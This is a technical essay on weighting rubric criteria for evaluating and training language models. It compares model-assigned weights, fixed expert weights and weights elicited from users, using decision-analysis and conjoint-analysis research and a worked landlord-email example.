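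The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of weights. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, equal weighting matched 58.9% of the labels when GPT-4.1-mini marked the criteria and 80.2% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. ICW added between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the judge, so a developer with a weak judge should replace it before working on the weights.

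Weights assigned directly by a model look better in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, who also used JudgeBench. These weights beat equal ones for all seven ways of building the rubrics, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. The largest gain came where equal weights did worst, at 54.3%, with rubrics written after seeing sample responses from a much weaker model. Where equal weights reached 70.0%, the gain was 2.4 points. In Yang and colleagues' test, which used a model trained to write rubrics, equal weights reached 76.2% and direct assignment added 0.8 points. The set-ups differ, but it makes sense that better rubrics gain less, because they contain fewer criteria that deserve little or no weight and so leave less for a model to correct.

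Some of the gain may come from reducing noise in the scores. Judges agreed least on the nice-to-have criteria in *Autorubric*, so giving those criteria less weight also reduces the effect of the noisiest marks. This could improve accuracy even if the user cared about every criterion equally.

The training results are more impressive. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on prompts from WildChat and scored them on BiGGen Bench, which uses criteria written for each task, and on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which measure how often a model's answers beat another model's. Each cell gives the score before training, after training with equal weights, and after training with ICW. The win rates are corrected for length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard.

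| Model | BiGGen Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.2 / 61.5 / 64.8 | 16.7 / 19.1 / 23.5 | 27.6 / 28.6 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 / 71.8 / 73.8 | 30.1 / 33.8 / 37.7 | 53.4 / 56.9 / 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.8 / 77.7 / 79.8 | 42.1 / 43.7 / 46.4 | 72.3 / 74.2 / 75.2 |

ICW beats equal weights in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.5 points. On AlpacaEval, switching from equal weights to ICW raised the score more than training with equal weights had. These results are hard to reconcile with the ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, in which the labels had no effect.

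GPT-4.1 both chose the weights for ICW and judged the trained models on all three benchmarks. A model that learned to meet the requirements GPT-4.1 weighted most heavily would score well with GPT-4.1 even if users would weight them differently. The comparison needs human judges, or at least a model from another company as judge, to show that the weights made the models better for users.

### One set of weights for many requests

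Setting separate weights for each request may be unnecessary. *RUBAS*, which trains agents to use tools safely, grades them on four dimensions, which are whether they choose safe tools, give those tools safe inputs, write a safe final response, and help the user. It compared weights that a model generated for each task with fixed weights that the researchers chose. Across three trained models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and usefulness scores ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher.

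These fixed weights are far from equal and depend on the type of request. For harmful requests, safe tool choice has a weight of 3.0 and helpfulness has 0. For harmless requests, safe tool choice has 0.5 and helpfulness has 3.0. The result therefore supports expert weights in general but casts doubt on the value of adjusting them to each request. A developer could also set weights by type of letter, with one set for letters that assert a legal right and another for thank-you notes.

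Removing a dimension altogether had much larger effects than fine-tuning its weight, as was also the case with the essential-only rubrics. Without the dimension for safe responses, the safety score of one model fell by 12.0 points. Without the dimension for safe tool inputs, safety rose by 6.2 points but usefulness fell by 3.8.

RUBAS also limits how far a response can make up for a fatal failure. Its designers can mark a criterion as non-negotiable, and an agent that violates it gets a penalty score for the whole dimension. An expert could mark the tenant's repair request as non-negotiable. HealthBench has no such rule and just adds up the points.

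### A guess about the user

All these methods rely on someone's idea of what the user needs. For ICW, Yang and colleagues limit this reliance by instructing the model to use only the request and the rubric, never to guess at human preferences, and to rank one criterion above another only when the request gives a reason.

The tenant's request gives almost no information about how much each requirement matters. It states all four and does not mention a dispute or a friendship. A model following the instructions might put the repair request first, since that is the purpose of the email, and call the other three equal. If the repair gets three times the weight of each of the others, the weights would be 0.50 for the repair and 0.17 for each of the rest. Response 2 would then win, as it does under equal weights, both for the tenant who is preparing for court and for the one who has tea with the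 landlord. Letting the model guess would not fix this, because any single guess about the clause's weight would be wrong for one of them.

The benchmarks mostly cannot detect this kind of error, because their labels do not come from the person who made the request. JudgeBench's labels reflect factual and logical correctness, and ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, uses the preferences of human annotators. ICW's largest gain, 4.2 points, came on a benchmark that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, and ICW prompts the model to rank explicit instructions above general quality. The gain shows that the model can follow this sensible rule, but the rule doesn't help when the choice is between two things the user explicitly asked for.

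The priorities a model assigns can also depend on the phrasing of the question. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared how language models rated values such as safety and transparency in the abstract with how they ranked concrete requirements based on those values. The two matched exactly in only 17.7% of 192 cases, although they were within two ranks of each other in 78%. Transparency in banking, for example, ranked high in the abstract but low among concrete requirements.

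The best evidence that a model's guesses at weights partly reflect what users care about comes from Shen and colleagues. One of their benchmarks contains 10,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type their own prompts and choose between two answers, so each voter judges answers to their own request. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, equal weights predicted 71.2% of the votes and the model's weights predicted 72.6%. With Llama 3.1-405B, the figures were 68.2% and 69.7%. On a sample this large, gains of about 1.5 points are probably not due to chance.

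Shen and colleagues did better, reaching 73.7% and 70.9%, by correcting for correlated criteria and ignoring importance. They argue that assigned weights work well only when one criterion clearly dominates and the model can identify it. In open-ended requests, many criteria each carry a little information about which response people will prefer, so avoiding double counting may matter more than finding the most important criterion. However, weighting by importance and correcting for correlation address different problems, and a rubric could use both.

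Weights assigned by experts are easier to defend than weights assigned by models, because users can be wrong about what serves them. A patient may care most about a reassuring tone and not know that one symptom calls for an ambulance. A physician who gives 10 points to a warning about that symptom is protecting the patient's interests. A lawyer may know that a wrong clause would cause a tenant to lose a case, but how much that risk matters depends on whether there will be a case, and the lawyer would have to ask the tenant.

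## The case for asking users directly

The most direct way to find out how much each requirement matters is to ask the tenant, who knows best what they want and can answer in seconds.

A rubric needs numbers, but people can know what they want without being able to put a number on it. Decision analysts have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is a rating scale. Suppose the tenant rates importance from 1 to 10 and gives the repair request 10, the clause 10, friendliness 8 and length 7. Users give up nothing by rating a requirement highly, so ratings bunch near the top, and the two requirements rated 10 tie even if the tenant cares more about one of them. The 10-point limit also favors Response 2, the friendly draft with the wrong clause. Response 1 wins only if the clause outweighs length and friendliness combined. Since the clause cannot get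 more than 10, the ratings for the other two would have to total less than 10. At least one would then be 4 or lower, and few people would rate something they specifically asked for that low.

Dividing 100 points among the requirements removes the ceiling, because each point given to one is taken from another. The tenant might give the clause 40, the repair request 30, friendliness 20 and length 10, and Response 1 would win by 0.70 to 0.60. But moving a single step of ten points from the clause to friendliness would reverse the result. The numbers look more precise than they are. Ranking the four requirements would also produce exactly these weights, so the points may carry no information about how much more the clause matters.

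Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, found signs of this. They had 407 people, mostly students, think of three jobs relevant to their own situation and weight up to five attributes of those jobs using five methods. When people could use any numbers they liked, 35% used only multiples of ten and another 33% used only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, concludes that people's numbers mostly express rank order. Someone who starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points might continue with 20, 40 and 70, while the same person, starting with 100 for the most important, might continue with 90, 80 and 70. If the tenant ranked the clause first, then the repair request, friendliness and length, Response 1 would win with the first set of numbers and Response 2 with the second.

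Swing weighting has the tenant consider what failing each requirement would look like, which ratings and points do not. The tenant imagines an email that fails all four requirements: it gives the deadline as "as soon as possible" instead of Friday, cites the wrong clause, runs to 125 words and sounds brisk. The tenant gives 100 points to fixing the failure they would fix first, fewer to the second, and so on. The result might be 100 for the clause, 60 for the Friday deadline, 30 for friendliness and 10 for length. If the imagined email instead ran to 600 words and insulted the landlord, friendliness might rise to 70 and length to 50, and Response 2 would win.

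Swing weighting still requires people to give numbers, and 62% of the people in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment used only multiples of ten for it. In best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff, the tenant instead sees small sets of requirements and picks the most and least important in each. Four requirements make four sets of three. A tenant who consistently ranks the clause first, then the repair request, friendliness and length, would pick the clause as most important three times and length as least important three times. Subtracting "least" picks from "most" picks gives the requirements scores of +3, +1, −1 and −3, in that order.

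Best-worst scaling asks people to pick the most and least important requirements instead of rating each one. This makes it easier for a developer to compare tenants, since one tenant's 7 may mean the same as another's 9. But a tenant who slightly prefers one requirement makes the same picks as one who would sacrifice all the others for it. Researchers can estimate the size of the difference by pooling many people's picks, since two requirements of similar importance will split the picks between them. For a single tenant, the method gives little more than a ranking, which a developer can get for four requirements by asking which matter most and least, then which of the remaining two matters more.

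The table shows the weights from all these answers, with the best-worst picks converted to weights by rank.

| Method | A: repair | B: clause | C: length | D: friendly | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 100 points | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Swing, mild failures | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
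| Swing, severe failures | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Best-worst, by rank | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In practice, the methods disagree less often than this. In the job experiment, all five methods ranked the same job first for 69% of people. The form of the question could have changed the choice for the other 31%.

### Weights that ignore the size of the failure

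Pöyhönen gives the example of a job seeker who says salary matters most but would not take an otherwise worse job for 10 Finnish marks more. The statement is sincere, but it would give a bad result in a weighted sum if the jobs on offer paid almost the same.

Experimenters test whether people adjust an attribute's weight to its range by changing the gap between the best and worst options on that attribute. If the gap halves, the weight should halve relative to the others, at least when each extra unit is worth the same. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted too little with both methods it tested. Its index of adjustment is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the average in that study as 0.34,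 with results between 0.17 and 0.75.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. Monat reports a range sensitivity index of only 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, compared with 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off weights, in which people adjust one option until they like it exactly as much as another. So describing the failures helps a lot, but people still do not adjust fully.

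An example from Monat shows how much harm the remaining error can do. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. A Cavalier costs \$15,900 and an Accord \$16,100, and the Accord is better on the other three attributes. If the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0, the Cavalier wins 7.0 to 3.0 because it is \$200 cheaper. Adjusting fully for the narrow range of prices would lower the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord would win easily. With an index of 0.62, the same as for swing weighting, the weight would fall only to 0.51, and the Cavalier would still win by about 5.1 to 4.9. Monat chose the numbers to show the error at its worst, with a heavily weighted attribute on which the options barely differ. But a rubric can easily produce the same situation. If every draft of the tenant's email has between 115 and 125 words,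 a yes-or-no check at 120 words makes drafts pass or fail over a trivial difference.

People may have good reasons for not adjusting their importance weights. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggests that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the options change slightly. A tenant who calls brevity important is probably picturing a landlord faced with a full page, not with five extra words. That answer is reasonable, but the developer cannot see how much extra length the tenant had in mind.

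Comparing requirements two at a time does not seem to help. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* tested the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), Saaty's method of building weights from pairwise comparisons, and found it significantly less sensitive to range than swing or trade-off weights. The language model in Yang and colleagues' method also compares criteria in pairs, so it could make the same mistake unless the criteria describe what failure looks like.

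The error also seems to occur outside the laboratory. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews 61 environmental and energy decisions. In one, about wind farms, a stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times as much weight as a 117-million-euro difference in investment costs. Someone could really hold that view, but it seems more likely that the stakeholder was comparing public acceptance with money in general.

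For the tenant, the remedy is to describe the specific failure in the question. "Would you accept 150 words to keep the lease clause?" is much less likely to lead to the error than "How important is length?" A model that has already written some drafts can take the numbers for the question from them.

### Splitting and evenness

The splitting problem affects people's own weights too. Weber and colleagues described three objectives using three to six attributes in total and had people weight the attributes. Under several weighting methods, people gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

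In Pöyhönen's data, people who weighted two objectives as wholes gave them nearly even weights on average, 0.53 and 0.47. When they weighted the parts instead, two for one objective and four for the other, the four-part objective averaged 0.64. But one person in that group gave it 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts, and for some people splitting lowered the weight. A developer therefore can't correct an individual tenant's answers by subtracting the average error.

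Warning people about the effect does not reliably remove it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training on local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the effect appeared even when participants were told to avoid it, and some students treated the task as an arithmetic exercise.

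A developer could ask the tenant to weight only the four requirements, then divide each weight among that requirement's checks. This stops the number of checks from influencing the tenant, but how the requirements are grouped still affects the weights. In the real decisions that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed, people usually weighted broad objectives first and then the parts of each. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the parts of the smallest group had a higher average weight than the parts of the largest, apparently because people gave the groups similar totals whatever their size. If a form put the repair request and the clause under "content" and left friendliness as its own category, friendliness would probably get more weight.

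The tendency towards similar totals may be part of a more general pull towards equal weights. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, model people as starting from equal weights and then adjusting too little. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, compared five methods with 146 students who were choosing a means of public transport. Dividing points, swing weighting and a related method gave more even weights than AHP and the best-worst method, in which people compare every attribute with the most and the least important one. (Despite the name, this is not best-worst scaling.)

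However, more uneven weights are not necessarily more accurate. In AHP, people choose phrases such as "strongly more important", which traditionally stands for a ratio of 5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave some people a version in which it stood for 2.33, and they used the phrase almost as often, in 18% of comparisons compared with 22% on the traditional scale. With the traditional scale, the most important attribute of a job counted nearly four times as much as the second. It counted a little over twice as much with the other scale, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much when people chose their own numbers. Most of that difference comes from the scale, and the data don't show which ratio is right.

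Evidence from real decisions also suggests that people are not strongly drawn towards equal weights. Across 96 sets of weights for two to four main objectives, Marttunen and colleagues found that the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. People with a stake in a decision may have stronger views than students in an experiment. If so, a tenant without heating should answer more like the stakeholders than the students.

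### Stated weights against conjoint analysis

These errors would matter less if stated weights still predicted what people choose. Market researchers have compared stated weights with conjoint analysis, which infers weights from people's judgments of whole products.

*Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis* (Dahan, Hauser and colleagues, 2002) reports one of the more realistic tests. More than 300 people each received \$100 to spend on one of five new laptop bags, and kept the bag and the change. Beforehand, each person had answered questions about nine features and the price, using one of three methods assigned at random. One was adaptive conjoint analysis, then the industry standard, which combines how important people say each attribute is with their judgments of pairs of bags. Another, the polyhedral method, used only judgments of pairs, and selected each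 new pair to rule out as many of the remaining possible importance weights as possible. It predicted the purchases more accurately than adaptive conjoint analysis did.

This counts against stated weights, but not decisively, because the two methods also chose their pairs of bags differently. Combining components of the methods afterward predicted even better. Dahan and colleagues had expected stated importances to work well for the bags, since buyers can picture adding or leaving out a phone holder or a side pocket. They expected stated importances to be less accurate for features that usually come bundled together, as tone and length do. A tenant has probably never had to decide what friendliness is worth by itself.

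Other comparisons have favored asking people directly. Market researchers tried to improve on stated weights by adding a conjoint exercise about each person's most important attributes, but the stated weights alone predicted slightly better than the combination, although the difference was not statistically significant. A later method had people compare the importance of two attributes at a time and used their earlier answers to choose each pair. In a study of digital cameras with 12 attributes, it predicted people's top choices correctly 35% to 52% more often than adaptive conjoint analysis, the polyhedral method or the traditional way of asking for importance. It also beat all three in a study of laptops with 14 attributes.

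So a direct question can do better or worse than a conjoint exercise, depending on how good the question is. The gap between the old and new ways of asking directly was about as large as the gap between the new way and conjoint. But all of this evidence is about products. A test closer to the tenant's email is possible with PRISM, a dataset in which people stated their priorities and then rated chatbots' responses.

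### When a question is worth the interruption

A chatbot can ask users about their priorities before it responds, but every question delays the response and takes the user some effort. The value of asking depends on how likely the user's reply is to change the draft and how much that change would improve it.

Suppose the tenant who expects a dispute has the unequal weights from the first example, so Response 1 scores 0.75 and Response 2 scores 0.55. A tenant on good terms with the landlord might have weights of 0.50 for the repair, 0.10 for the clause, 0.15 for length and 0.25 for friendliness, which give Response 1 a score of 0.60 and Response 2 a score of 0.90. Sending the wrong draft costs the first tenant 0.20 and the second 0.30. If $p$ is the probability of a dispute, a model that does not ask should send the draft with the smaller expected loss, and a truthful answer is worth the loss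 that it avoids:

$$V=\min\left(0.20\,p,\;0.30\,(1-p)\right)$$

At $p=0.5$ the answer is worth 0.10, and its value peaks at 0.12 when $p=0.6$. At $p=0.95$ it is worth only 0.015, because the model would almost certainly send the right draft without asking. The calculation assumes that a loss of 0.10 is equally bad for both tenants, which may not be true, because each tenant's weights add up to 1 however much is at stake. It also leaves out how much the email matters. A tenant facing a winter without heating should be willing to answer a question that would annoy someone sending a birthday message.

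Asking has no value if one draft can meet all four requirements, and 120 words are probably enough for a polite request with a deadline and a clause. The model should therefore try to write that draft first and ask only if it has to give something up. It will have to do so fairly often with harder requests, on which even the best models tend to miss something.

The best question may be about the user's circumstances rather than the weights themselves. A tenant can answer "Do you expect your landlord to dispute this?" without using a rating scale. A lawyer could prepare one set of weights for disputes and another for friendly requests, and the tenant's answer would determine which to use. This combines the lawyer's knowledge of what a wrong clause can do with the tenant's knowledge of the landlord. It works only if someone has anticipated the circumstance that matters. The lawyer might not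 anticipate, for example, that the tenant wants a short email because the landlord reads English slowly.

Asking users for full weights soon tires them. Dahan and colleagues report that in online surveys, interest and reliability drop quickly after eight to twelve repetitive questions. Rating four requirements is well within that limit, but comparing every pair in a ten-criterion rubric would take 45 questions, even without repeating them in reverse order.

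Asking users for their priorities to use in training also requires them to be present. The stored requests that Viswanathan and colleagues used came from people who had long since left the conversation. A developer who wanted their priorities would have had to ask at the time, and would have heard only from those willing to answer.

Another option is to show the tenant both drafts. Reading two emails takes longer than answering one question, but the tenant sees exactly how long and how cold Response 1 is, and can pick a draft without assigning numbers. Picking Response 1 also shows that the tenant gives the clause more weight than length and friendliness combined, at least for failures of that size.

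## The case for inferring weights from choices

A planned series of choices between pairs of drafts can reveal how much weight the tenant gives each requirement, though a single choice reveals only a little. Market researchers and economists have spent decades working out how to plan such a series.

Proponents of inferring weights from choices trust choices more than ratings because choosing involves a trade-off. The tenant can rate a requirement highly without giving anything up, but picking Response 1 means accepting a long, cold email. The tenant also doesn't have to come up with numerical weights, because an analyst works them out from the choices.

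Ratings and choices often broadly agree. *Understanding citizens’ attitudes within user-centered digital health ecosystems*, a German study, reports that both kinds of method seem to put the same attributes in the top and bottom groups and differ only in the order within each group. That agreement is not enough to choose between the tenant's two drafts, because even a correct ranking of the requirements may not determine which draft is better.

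### From rankings to choices

The theory began with the problem that preferences, unlike lengths, can't be measured by laying rulers end to end. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that if a person's ranking of combinations of attributes meets certain conditions, each attribute has a numerical scale, and adding up the values reproduces the ranking. One condition is that preferences on one attribute must not depend on the others. For example, a tenant who prefers a friendly email when the clause is right must also prefer a friendly one when the clause is wrong.

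Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, trace how marketing took up the idea. Green and Vithala Rao published the first article on it in a marketing journal in 1971, and Green and V. Srinivasan reviewed the field in 1978 and 1990. In conjoint studies, people ranked or rated descriptions of whole products, and analysts estimated how much each feature contributed to those judgments, which they called its part-worth.

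Economists came to this problem through transport forecasting. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden wanted to predict whether people would travel by car, bus or train. He recalls in Access Magazine that economists had no theory or statistical tools for forecasting such either-or choices. He built a model of individual travelers' choices and tested it on BART, the San Francisco rail system, before it opened. The model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden adds that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because the model overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would use buses. Such errors can cancel out in a total, but a rubric needs an accurate weight for each requirement.

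In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined McFadden's model with the planned product descriptions used in marketing. The result was the discrete choice experiment, which marketers call choice-based conjoint analysis. It let researchers ask people to choose between options that did not exist yet. *Design and Analysis of Simulated Choice or Allocation Experiments* applies the same method to travel.

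Conjoint studies have had commercial successes. Before New Jersey and New York introduced electronic toll tags, they surveyed more than 3,000 people about possible versions. Green and colleagues report that the study forecast 49% usage and usage was 44% seven years later. They helped run many of the studies they describe, so the studies are probably not a representative sample.

### Utility and the logit model

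The model assumes that each option has a utility for the person choosing, a number for how good it is to them, and that they pick the option with the highest utility. For draft $i$,

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad V_i = \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if draft $i$ meets requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the utility coefficient $\beta_j$ is how much meeting that requirement adds to a draft's utility. The random term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything the analyst has not measured, such as a phrase the tenant dislikes or a lapse of attention.

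The analyst can estimate $V$ but never sees $\varepsilon$, so the model can only give a probability. The tenant picks draft 1 if its lead in $V$ is larger than whatever advantage the random terms give draft 2:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = P(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < V_1 - V_2)$$

To get a number, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the random terms. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a hump with a longer tail on the right, with independent draws for each draft. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, which gives the logit model:

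$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(V_1 - V_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}}$$

Suppose the coefficients are 1.2 for the repair request, 1.8 for the clause, 0.4 for length and 0.6 for friendliness. Response 1 meets only the first two requirements, so its utility is 3.0. Response 2 misses only the clause, so its utility is 2.2. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the tenant would pick Response 1 about 69% of the time.

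With more than two options, each one's probability is $e^{V_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{V_k}$ over all the options. A known flaw of this version is that the ratio between two options' probabilities never depends on the other options. If the tenant also saw a near-copy of Response 1, the model would give each cold draft 41% and cut Response 2 from 31% to 18%. In reality, the tenant would mostly choose the near-copy in place of Response 1, not Response 2. Showing only two drafts at a time avoids this problem.

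### Choosing attributes, levels and pairs

Szinay, Cameron and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, describe how to design a choice experiment, using one about stop-smoking apps as an example. Their initial literature review and interviews suggested 14 factors that might affect whether someone downloads a health app. They kept five: price, developer, star rating, description and images. The usual advice is to use fewer than ten attributes, because people have to keep all of them in mind.

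The next step is to choose the levels, which are the values each attribute can take. People may ignore an attribute if its levels are too close together, such as app ratings of 4.7 and 4.8 stars. Szinay and colleagues were unsure about two attributes, so they surveyed 34 people to find suitable ranges for them. They also warn that an attribute with more levels can seem more important, which is a reason to give every attribute about the same number of levels.

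For the landlord email, the attributes are the four requirements. Each needs at least two levels, one that meets the requirement and one that fails it in a specified way. The experimenter might use 110 and 200 words for length. A third level of 600 words would show whether going far over the limit is worse than going slightly over.

The number of combinations grows quickly as requirements are added. Four requirements with two levels each make 16 possible drafts and 120 possible pairs. Szinay and colleagues used 96 of the 432 possible versions of the smoking apps, arranged in 48 pairs. They split the pairs between four surveys so that each person made only 12 choices. In a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, Green and colleagues report that 64 of the 186,624 possible cards were enough to estimate the effect of every level, with each respondent seeing only eight.

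Such a small sample works if the experimenter chooses it so that the attributes vary independently, which statisticians call an orthogonal design. Four pairs are enough for the landlord email. The table shows how often a large group of tenants would pick the first draft if they all had the coefficients above. It also gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the share picking the first draft to the share picking the second. In the logit model, the log-odds equal the difference in utility between the two drafts.

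| Pair | First draft meets | Second draft meets | Share picking the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | none | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| 2 | A, B | C, D | 88.1% | 2.0 |
| 3 | A, C | B, D | 31.0% | −0.8 |
| 4 | A, D | B, C | 40.1% | −0.4 |

An analyst who sees only the shares can recover every coefficient. For the clause (B), they add the log-odds of the pairs in which the first draft has the right clause, subtract the log-odds of the pairs in which the second draft has it, and divide by four:

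$$\beta_B = \frac{4.0 + 2.0 - (-0.8) - (-0.4)}{4} = 1.8$$

The other requirements cancel out because each appears as often on the same side as the clause as on the opposite side. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the repair request, 0.4 for length and 0.6 for friendliness. In a real survey, the shares are noisy and there are usually more pairs than coefficients, so the analyst instead uses a computer to find the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

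The first pair is needed even though almost everyone prefers a draft that meets all four requirements to one that meets none. The other three pairs each set two requirements against two others, so adding 10 to every coefficient would leave their predictions unchanged. The resulting weights would be almost equal, yet they would fit the choices in those three pairs just as well. An experiment therefore needs some pairs in which one draft meets more requirements than the other.

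It can still use a better pair than the first. *Hospital preferences of nursing students in Korea* lists four properties of good choice sets, which come from Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina:

- Each level appears equally often.
- Attributes vary independently of each other.
- Options in the same set share as few levels as possible.
- Options in the same set are about equally attractive.

The four pairs have the first three properties, but the first pair clearly lacks the fourth. Suppose the experimenter replaces that pair with a choice between a draft that only asks for the repair and one that meets the other three requirements. About 17% of tenants would pick the repair-only draft. With the same number of choices, the standard errors for length and friendliness would fall by about a fifth, while the standard error for the repair request would rise by about a sixth. Experimenters call a design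 efficient when it gives up some independence between attributes for more precision overall.

To find such a design, the experimenter needs some idea of the coefficients before collecting choices. They can assume the coefficients are all zero, use fixed guesses from a pilot study, or, as Szinay and colleagues did, specify a range of plausible values. A bad guess makes the estimates less precise but does not by itself bias them.

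Political scientists often skip this planning and randomize every attribute. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain why randomization isolates each effect. If chance decides whether a draft cites the right clause, drafts with and without it are alike on average in every other way, so the difference in how often people pick them must come from the clause. With the tenant's coefficients and all 16 drafts equally likely, drafts with the right clause would win 66% of their comparisons and the others 34%. This 32-point difference is the clause's average effect, and it is valid even if utilities do not add up as the logit model assumes.

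Experimenters must also decide whether to offer "neither" as an answer. Szinay and colleagues offered it because people can choose not to download any app. A tenant can likewise reject both drafts and write their own email, but answering "neither" would not show how they trade one requirement against another.

### From coefficients to weights

Marketers summarize the results with an importance score. An attribute's utility range is the part-worth of its best level minus that of its worst, and its importance is its share of the total:

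$$I_j = \frac{\max_l \beta_{jl} - \min_l \beta_{jl}}{\sum_k \left(\max_l \beta_{kl} - \min_l \beta_{kl}\right)}$$

Here $\beta_{jl}$ is the part-worth of level $l$ of attribute $j$. When a requirement can only be met or missed, its range is its coefficient. The tenant's coefficients add up to 4.0, so the importance scores are 0.30 for the repair request, 0.45 for the clause, 0.10 for length and 0.15 for friendliness. These are the unequal weights from the first example.

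Like swing weights, importance scores depend on how bad the failures are. If the long drafts had 600 words instead of 200, and the coefficient for length rose from 0.4 to 1.6, the weight for length would rise from 0.10 to 0.31 and Response 2 would win. A choice experiment at least records the range of failures people saw, so a developer can check whether that range matches the failures in the model's drafts.

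When many people take part, the order of averaging also affects the importance scores. *Clinical genome sequencing and population preferences for information about ‘incidental’ findings* reports a study in which people chose what kinds of genetic findings they would want to hear about. The average part-worths had a range of 131.7 for disease severity and 29.7 for whether treatment exists, a ratio of more than four to one. But the importance scores were 21.9% and 10.8%, about two to one, probably because the software calculated importance for each person and then averaged. Opposite preferences cancel out in the average part-worths, but each person's ranges are always positive, so they do not cancel. Random error in each person's estimates also inflates the ranges.

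### The same sum as a rubric reward

These weights can go straight into a rubric because the two formulas have the same form. A rubric reward adds up weights for the criteria that a draft meets, and $V$ adds up coefficients for them. If the judge's marks are the $x$ values and the weights are the importance scores, the reward is the utility divided by the sum of the coefficients. This gives the same rewards as in the first example, 0.75 (3.0/4.0) for Response 1 and 0.55 (2.2/4.0) for Response 2. The choice probability can then be written in terms of rewards:

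$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma\big(4.0\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

Dividing by 4.0 discards the overall size of the coefficients. A second tenant with coefficients a quarter as large would have the same weights but would pick Response 1 only 55% of the time. Small coefficients can mean that someone cares little about any of the requirements or that they choose carelessly, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Discarding the size hardly matters for training with GRPO, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

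Because the two formulas have the same form, they also share a limitation. In both, a friendly tone adds the same amount whether or not the email asks for the repair. A choice experiment can test this assumption by including interactions, which are extra coefficients for combinations of attributes, but it then needs more pairs. A plain rubric can include an interaction only as another criterion, such as "asks for the repair in a friendly way."

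Interactions between attributes matter more for some choices than for others. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear model with neural networks that can learn interactions. The networks raised accuracy from 71.9% to 78.9% on the Moral Machine survey, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare, and from 61.8% to 68.8% on choices between cars. For the car choices, however, a measure of how well the model's scores separate the two answers barely changed, from 0.659 to 0.661. The Moral Machine data contain about 15 million choices with more than 20 attributes. An email with four requirements has fewer possible interactions, and a developer would have far fewer choices from which to learn them.

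### Why ordinary preference data is different

AI developers already have large collections of choices between responses, and they commonly train reward models on them with the same logistic formula. Estimating the weights from these choices would be much cheaper than collecting new ones, but nobody planned how the responses differ, which makes the weights harder to estimate.

The data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, include 29,347 rated responses from real conversations. The study measured attributes of these responses afterwards, using a program to score positive sentiment and another measure for variety of vocabulary. This approach shows what people reward in responses that models write, but makes it harder to tell which attribute they are rewarding.

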